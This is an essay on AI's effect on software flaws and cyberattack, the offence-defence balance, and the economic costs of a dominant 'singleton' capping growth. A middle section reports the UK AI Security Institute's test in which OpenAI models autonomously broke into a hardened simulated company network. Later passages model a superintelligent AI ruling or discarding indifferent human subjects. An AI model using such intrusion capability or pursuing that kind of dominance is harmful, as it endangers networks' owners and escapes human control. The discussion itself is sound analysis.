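*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November. That is over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of the increase to AI. It estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws, much the same share as before, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

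If the total has doubled and the share exploited hasn't changed, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws. Google's narrower count shows a smaller rise. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the yearly rate rose by about two thirds.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1 percent of AI-discovered software flaws by July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But an attacker may need only one, and some of these flaws were very new.

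Large software makers can fix flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The volunteers and companies who maintain the core of the Linux operating system fixed over a thousand in a month, according to a speech by Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Neither number measures how many flaws remain or how many users have installed the fixes. Delays in installing fixes matter because Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study a published fix and exploit the flaw on machines that lack it.

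Small projects fix flaws much more slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and developers access to a powerful AI model for finding flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and lists the results in a public ledger. By 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings, and only 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

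Most of the 37,966 have never reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that by October its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It is fairer to compare the number of fixes with the 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a figure from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that measure maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. Even this is probably too low, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially recorded flaws to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger lists as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, adds that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

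So the true rate is uncertain, but for open-source software it looks well below the half that the defender needs in the modified model. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received did not describe security flaws.

One hopeful sign for defenders in the ledger is that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in eight weeks. VulnCheck treats this as a failure, because other people had time to find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But the increase also suggests that separate searches now often find the same flaws, which helps defenders if somebody fixes them.

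AI could also speed up the repair of software flaws, though it was not yet reliable in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. The researchers work for a security company, and both models are now out of date.

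There may be a more lasting reason why defenders are slower. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent's attempt fails, but a hospital that lets an agent change its computers may have to cancel operations if the change goes wrong.

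When Chismon wrote, nobody had yet seen attacks rise as fast as fixes. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Defenders already knew how to stop these attacks, but many organisations hadn't done so.

### A simulated company network

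The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI can attack a network with most basic security measures in place. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

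GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), its median run cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

If defensive advantage means that protection costs less than a successful attack, this network didn't have it. The comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, since a company could reuse a good design thousands of times. But an attacker can reuse a model too, and the attack cost only $168.

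The test left out much that would help a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main limits. Automatic protection was running, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and removing them. The software was missing recent fixes, released over the previous months. A setup mistake gave the models better initial access than AISI intended, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. An alert security team might notice an intruder well within 15 hours.

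However, some of the things the test left out would help a real attacker. The network was small and tidy, with no forgotten old machines and no employees who could be tricked. The test therefore shows that careful preparation alone no longer stops the best models, but it doesn't show who would win if the defender also used such a model to guard the network. A singleton would certainly use one, so a test with that kind of defence would be the most relevant, but AISI has not yet published one.

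### Buterin's case for defence and the dangerous interval

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known case for relying on defence in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect their users without giving them power over anyone else, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and encryption. He thinks strong defence would also make people freer, because communities that can protect themselves, as the Swiss could in their mountains, have less need of a powerful ruler. Buterin distrusts plans to save the world that give a small group enormous power, and most versions of a singleton would do that.

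Even so, he doesn't rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested that if milder rules proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give defenders time to prepare. This would be a severe but temporary cap on growth.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, think defensive technology is worth building but will not be enough. They suggest that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers permanently. A software company can send a fix to every customer within hours, but protecting people against a new disease takes much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Buterin's answer would be to prepare defences that work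 against many diseases at once, such as clean air, which helps against almost anything that spreads through it. Nobody knows whether this would be enough against a disease designed to spread.

Scher and colleagues also argue that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but that AI will probably be able to attack them before that work is finished. The software evidence from 2026 fits this well. Between April and December, models went from defeating a weakly defended network to defeating a hardened one, while many organisations still hadn't fixed weaknesses they knew about.

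The middle of such a transition could be the worst part. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence is very strong, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be short and cheap. They do worst in between, when they need large armies to deter each other and their wars are big. A singleton might prevent those wars, but it would have to pay for the force needed.

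If the dangerous period lasts ten years, the singleton may need to limit growth for only those ten years. But if a weapon always favours the attacker, defence can never replace the limit.

### Strong defence protects the singleton's subjects from it

If the transition goes well and defence becomes strong everywhere, a singleton has a different problem, because a rival can use the same defences to resist it.

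Suppose an attacker needs b times the defender's resources to win, and the singleton has L times the resources of its strongest rival. The rival can't conquer the singleton if L is greater than 1/b, and the singleton can overpower the rival only if L is greater than b. If b is 3, the singleton survives with just over a third of its rival's resources but needs more than three times its rival's resources to impose anything by force. If b is 1,000, the two thresholds are a thousandth of the rival's resources and a thousand times them.

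The earlier calculation that a millionfold head start lasts 575 years assumed that a tenfold lead was enough to overpower a rival. If b is 1,000, the singleton can do so for only about 345 years, although the rival could not conquer it until about year 1,036. For almost seven centuries in between, it would be safe from conquest but unable to make a determined rival obey. By Bostrom's definition it would no longer be a singleton, since it could not control what happened in its own domain.

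This result may satisfy someone who only wants to prevent conquest. If nobody can conquer anybody, a minimal singleton that exists to stop conquest has nothing left to do, and Buterin would probably prefer a world without one. But most proposals also want the singleton to prevent other things, such as a dangerous AI project or the torture of digital minds behind Yudkowsky's impenetrable walls. The draft treaty's last resort is to disrupt a violator's work, which would be impossible if nobody could break into, sabotage or bomb the violator's data centres.

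The singleton could still use trade as leverage, since a country with unbreakable software may depend on others for chips, fuel or food. This works only while the country can't supply itself, and a rich country is more likely to be able to. So even with excellent defence, the singleton has some reason to worry about its rivals' growth.

The singleton could also put inspectors or monitoring devices in place before the defences went up, so they wouldn't need to break in later. For software, this would mean a reserved way into every important computer, which is itself a kind of flaw. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a rival that searches hard enough finds every flaw the singleton has left open. The singleton could keep its own computers free of such entrances, but its subjects would be less safe from one another.

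### Getting defences first, or withholding them

A head start in defence would solve the problem for a while. In the ten-flaw example, suppose the singleton and its rival run the same software, and the singleton has found all ten flaws while the rival has found five. If each side secretly fixes its own copies, the singleton still has five ways into the rival's computers, while the rival cannot break into the singleton's. Once the rival finds and fixes the other five flaws, the singleton can no longer break in either, and growing faster would not help because there are no more flaws to find.

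The head start might be short, because models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only a few months. AISI warned, though, that these models might take longer to match the most recent jumps in hacking ability. A company like Microsoft can fix a great many flaws in a few months, but that isn't nearly enough time to protect everyone who uses old software.

To make the advantage last, the singleton would have to keep good defences from its rivals. AI companies already restrict access to some of the relevant tools. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access to its flaw-finding models. The restrictions are meant to keep the tools from attackers, but these models are also useful for defence, so anyone without access has a harder time protecting themselves.

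Rulers have restricted defences before without capping wealth, as the Tokugawa shoguns did when they limited the lords' castles. On this precedent, a ban on certain defences sets a capability threshold without capping growth.

Secure software is much harder to separate from the rest of the economy than a castle is. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. American companies complained that they were losing customers, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. But a lot of software continued to support the weaker encryption allowed for export. In 2015 researchers showed that this still left many websites, including the National Security Agency's own, open to eavesdropping.

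A singleton could not copy this policy just by keeping the flaws it found secret, because other people would find them too. It would have to stop its subjects from looking for flaws in their own computers, or from fixing the ones they found. Such a ban would be close to a growth cap on one kind of technology, since it would apply whatever people wanted the technology for. People's incomes could keep rising, but every bank and hospital would have to run on computers that the singleton had kept easy to break into, and criminals would look for the same flaws.

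## What a lasting limit on growth would cost

A ban on finding software flaws would hold back one kind of technology, but a general growth cap would slow the whole economy, and the loss would increase for as long as the cap lasted. Over 100 years, 3 percent annual growth makes an economy about 19 times as large, while 1 percent makes it only about 2.7 times as large. If a singleton held growth to 1 percent instead of 3 percent to protect its supremacy, output at the end of the century would be 86 percent lower than it could have been. Iraq lost almost as large a share of its output within a few years, through war and the embargo, and everyone could see it. Fewer people would notice the loss under a slow cap, because they would never have had the wealth in the first place.

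### How much the missing income matters

The loss in welfare is smaller than the loss in output, because an extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. When γ is 2 or 3, welfare approaches a ceiling as income grows.

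| γ | Share of the welfare gain from a century of 3 percent growth that people still get at 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 87% |

So with γ at 2, people under the cap would on average have a seventh of the output they would have without it, but two thirds of the improvement in their lives. The poor would lose much more welfare than the average. Someone who starts on $2,000 a year loses 20 times as much welfare to the cap as someone who starts on $40,000, despite losing only a twentieth as much money.

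An analysis for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, published in 2026 on the blog ChatGDP, estimates how much income poor countries could lose to slower growth if AI transforms rich ones. It assumes that AI and robots take over most work in the leading economies within 15 years, and that a fully automated economy grows by 18 percent a year. It also assumes that the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China follow the same path 10 years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

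Each year cut from the lag would be worth about $42.6 trillion today, more than a third of the world's annual output. That is equivalent to saving 115 million lives by Coefficient Giving's usual conversion. It is also about $7,900 per person, in countries where the average income is $4,200. A singleton that withheld AI from these countries to protect its lead would lengthen the lag, and each extra year would cost them a similar amount.

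These figures depend on AI causing extremely fast growth, which most economists don't expect. According to the analysis, the lag would also matter much less if robots couldn't do most physical work. But the assumption that poor countries eventually complete the same path may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never finished adopting the technologies of earlier industrial revolutions. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

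### Delay and permanent stagnation

If the future is long, it matters enormously whether a capped economy eventually catches up. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 people at a time. If so, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concludes that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay uses up only a tiny part of that time. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, about as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk.

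This argument could support a growth cap of a century or two, since it implies that the delay would lose very little, but it works only because the delay ends. Suppose a permanent cap would certainly prevent extinction but leave humanity with only a fraction f of the value it could otherwise have achieved. The cap is then worthwhile only if the chance of surviving without it is below f. If the cap kept humanity on Earth with 10 billion people, f would be one in ten trillion on Bostrom's figures, so almost any chance of survival without the cap would be better. He also defines existential risk to include outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, which makes a permanent cap of this kind one of the disasters he wants to prevent.

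Humanity as a whole might lose little if the singleton capped its rivals but settled the stars itself, provided the lives it created there were good. The rivals would still lose a great deal.

A temporary cap could also fail to end, especially if the ruler who benefits from it decides when to lift it. Goertzel, for example, allowed for relaunching his AI Nanny at the end of its term. Suppose a cap would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent but has a 6 percent chance of becoming permanent. The chance of avoiding both disasters would fall from 90 percent to 89.3 percent, so the cap wouldn't be worth imposing even though it halves the risk of extinction.

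All of this assumes that it is a loss if possible people never exist. Someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will be born anyway has more reason to want faster progress, because many people alive today will die of old age before the technology that could have saved them arrives. Bostrom says that on this view, one has to balance the risk of dying while waiting against the risk of a catastrophe.

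### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tries to strike such a balance. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by g each year but also creates a risk δ each year that everyone dies. Society has to decide how many years to use it. One more year of AI adds g to consumption, and its cost is δ times v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore continue until

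v = g/δ

In the United States, economists value a year of life at roughly $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. If AI brings 10 percent growth with a 1 percent annual risk, society should stop when v reaches 10.

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
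|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In Jones's model, if the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent and γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 1, it is worth taking a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, society should stop pursuing this growth after less than five years. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society shouldn't start at all under any of the three values of γ. Jones made up both annual risk figures for illustration.

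People at different incomes would also disagree. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. At a 2 percent annual risk, that person would want more than five years of AI growth, while the average American would want none. If rich countries controlled the singleton, they would probably set a stricter cap than the poor would choose, and the poor would lose more from it.

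In Jones's second model, society takes the risk once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year forever. With γ at 2, raising growth to 10 percent is worth a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1 percent, because welfare has an upper limit. With γ close to 1, these cutoffs are 35 and 93 percent.

The cutoffs rise sharply if AI also helps people live longer. If it halves the death rate, the 4.9 percent cutoff rises to 29 percent, because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction are both ways of avoiding death. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse than that, so they would accept less risk.

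The models also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's work to cover pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pauses were worthwhile.

To justify a cap with this reasoning, a singleton has to show that losing its supremacy would endanger its subjects' lives. Suppose that without a cap a rival has a 20 percent chance of overthrowing it, and that one in ten such overthrows would lead to extinction. The cap then prevents a 2 percent risk of extinction, which is below Jones's cutoff of 4.9 percent, so the subjects would be better off with growth. The ruler may disagree, because the ruler would lose power in every successful overthrow, including the nine in ten that most people would survive.

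### Why rulers block growth

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models this conflict of interest. A ruler who collects taxes gains from higher output, but new technology can also enrich the ruler's opponents or cause unrest in places where the ruler has few soldiers. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

In their model, an innovation would multiply output by α, and the ruler permits it if

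α·P(½ + μ) ≥ P(½ + θμ − (α − 1))

The left side is the ruler's chance of keeping power if he permits the innovation, multiplied by the larger income. The right side is his chance of keeping power if he blocks it. μ is the ruler's advantage over challengers, and θ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage innovation would destroy. The last term reflects that citizens are more likely to overthrow a ruler who denies them a gain. P keeps each chance between 0 and 100 percent.

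The table shows three rulers who could raise output by 10 percent (α = 1.1), with θ set at 3.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power if growth is blocked | If growth is permitted | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | permit |
| 0.2 | 100% | 70% | block |
| 0.45 | 100% | 95% | permit |

The weakest ruler permits growth because citizens would probably remove a ruler who didn't. The strongest permits it because he can tolerate some unrest in return for more revenue. A ruler in the middle blocks growth because he is safe only as long as nothing changes. With these numbers, this happens when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

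Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some countries industrialised late. The British aristocracy was secure enough to tolerate factories and railways, and the German aristocracy was too from about 1850. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared revolution and resisted both. Between 1800 and 1913, industrial output per person rose about sevenfold in Britain and more than tenfold in Germany, but just over threefold in Russia. The fear was reasonable, because when Russia did industrialise, workers in its new industrial cities took part in the revolution of 1905. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation speculative, and these countries differed in many other ways.

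A singleton should be the most secure ruler, so in this model it would have little reason to block growth. But the result also depends on what the ruler wants. Acemoglu and Robinson find that rulers are more likely to block growth when power brings benefits that don't increase with output, such as feudal rents. If those benefits are large enough, only the chance of keeping power matters. Even the strongest ruler in the table would then block growth, because allowing it would lower that chance from 100 to 95 percent. A singleton whose main goal is to remain supreme would do the same if growth posed any danger to it.

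A singleton with nothing outside its domain would also lack a common reason to modernise, the threat from foreign powers. In the model, a ruler who fears invasion is less likely to block growth, because a poor country is easier to conquer. Russia's rulers changed their minds about industry after losing the Crimean War, and the shogunate lifted its ban on large ships after Perry arrived.

The exposed ruler may be a better model for a minimal singleton. If the singleton were a world federation, voters could regularly remove its officials while the federation itself stayed secure. An official who imposed a costly cap would risk losing the next election.

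### A ruler who gains from everyone's output

The economist Mancur Olson gave a more hopeful account of powerful rulers. A bandit who passes through a village once takes everything, but one who expects to rob the same people every year does better by taking only part of the harvest, so that they keep planting. Olson called this stake in future harvests the ruler's encompassing interest.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the idea to a superintelligent AI that has no rivals and doesn't care about people at all. It wants something they produce, such as zinc. If it steals everything, it gets S this year and only s every year afterwards, because people stop producing much. If it taxes them, it gets T every year. With β as the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's, it prefers to tax them if

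β(S − s) ≥ S − T

When S is 100, T is 40 and s is 5, the AI prefers taxation if β is at least 0.63. Thompson expects the AI to be very patient, because it could copy itself and would not die of old age. It might pay for its subjects' health care and education if this made them more productive.

This gives a singleton a reason to want growth if it can tax the result, which the Tokugawa shoguns could not. But Thompson's subjects can't threaten their ruler, however rich they become. A ruler who fears its subjects has to weigh the extra revenue against the extra danger.

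Suppose a ruler takes a fixed share of output and gets nothing after an overthrow. If both growth and the annual risk of overthrow are constant, the present value of its income is

first year's income / (discount rate + risk of overthrow − growth rate)

The ruler therefore gains from faster growth only if the growth rate rises by more percentage points than the annual risk of overthrow. It would allow 3 percent growth rather than cap it at 1 percent, even if this added almost two points to that risk. With two extra points of risk a year, a ruler that would otherwise face no risk has only about a one-in-seven chance of staying in power for a century.

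Few rulers would accept that, because a ruler may value the first palace much more than the tenth, and an overthrow may be fatal. With γ at 2 and the other preferences of Jones's average American, including a discount rate of 2 percent, the ruler would accept only about 0.08 points of extra annual risk. A singleton that must last for ever couldn't accept even that, because any constant annual risk eventually ends its rule. The encompassing interest is therefore a fairly weak protection against a growth cap. It works best when growth adds no lasting danger, but then the singleton has no security reason for a cap.

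A singleton has even less reason to let its subjects grow if it can do without them. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people because its own time would be worth more on harder problems. But a singleton with enough robots could mine the zinc too. If its subjects produced only 1 percent of its income, it would lose almost nothing by stopping their growth. As the singleton outgrows its subjects, they become less dangerous to it, but it also has less reason to care whether they prosper. Thompson suggests that people could still bribe a self-sufficient AI not to harm them, if they had something it wanted.

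### Without a rival to learn from

The economist Bryan Caplan worries that a world government could stay in power for a very long time by doing without progress. In extracts from *The Totalitarian Threat*, which he posted on Econlib (2005), he argues that problems with succession kept the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century from lasting. Such a regime needs new leaders who still believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must either let potential leaders learn from them, which may weaken their loyalty, or fall dangerously behind.

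On Caplan's reasoning, a world regime wouldn't face this choice, because it could suppress any innovation that might loosen its control and lose output but not power. He put the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at about 5 percent. In a later Econlib post (2008), he warned that uniting the world against a threat might be more dangerous than the threat itself, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

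Competition also shows people what their rulers have got wrong. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* gives the example of Eastern Europe, where people's knowledge of life in the West helped bring down communism. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, adds that a world regime would have no free neighbour for its subjects to envy and no rival state that could overthrow it.

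A minimal singleton could avoid much of this problem by leaving most policy to local governments, which could learn from one another's successes. A growth cap is harder to evaluate this way because, if it applied everywhere, there would be no uncapped economy for comparison. The singleton could exempt one region, but that region would be the most likely to become a rival.

Herb Kahler, a reader who commented on Caplan's extracts, pointed out in favour of world government that dictators often use a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, and the ruler of a united world would have no foreign enemies. But a singleton that fears every growing economy could find enemies among its own subjects.

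### Giving up one technology

A cap on a single dangerous technology may cost very little if everything else keeps growing. If giving it up lowered annual growth from 3 percent to 2.7 percent, the economy would take about 111 years instead of 100 to become 19 times larger. This assumes that other industries don't depend on the forbidden technology the way German farms depended on ammonia.

AI is a harder case because it could speed up growth in almost every industry. Jones's second model can still separate the cost of a ban on AI from the cost of a general cap. It compares each restriction with AI that brings 10 percent growth and no change in life expectancy. The restriction is worthwhile only if AI's risk of causing extinction exceeds the cutoff in the table. Jones's own cutoffs are for a ban on AI and assume that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without it. Setting that rate to zero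 gives the cutoffs for a cap that stops all growth.

| γ | Ban on AI, with 2 percent growth elsewhere | Cap that stops all growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 44% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7.0% |

With γ at 2 or 3, the danger needed to justify stopping all growth is at least two and a half times as large as the danger needed to justify a ban on AI. The ban would still reduce output enormously. After a century, an economy growing by 2 percent a year would be less than a thousandth of the size of one growing by 10 percent. But with γ at 2, people in the slower economy would get about 86 percent of the improvement in welfare that people in the faster one would get.

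Losing cures could be much worse than losing income, as the rise in Jones's cutoff from 4.9 to 29 percent shows. An exemption for medical AI, like the one in the draft treaty against superintelligence, would prevent some of the deaths a ban might otherwise cause, but nobody knows how many future treatments would depend on the forbidden systems.
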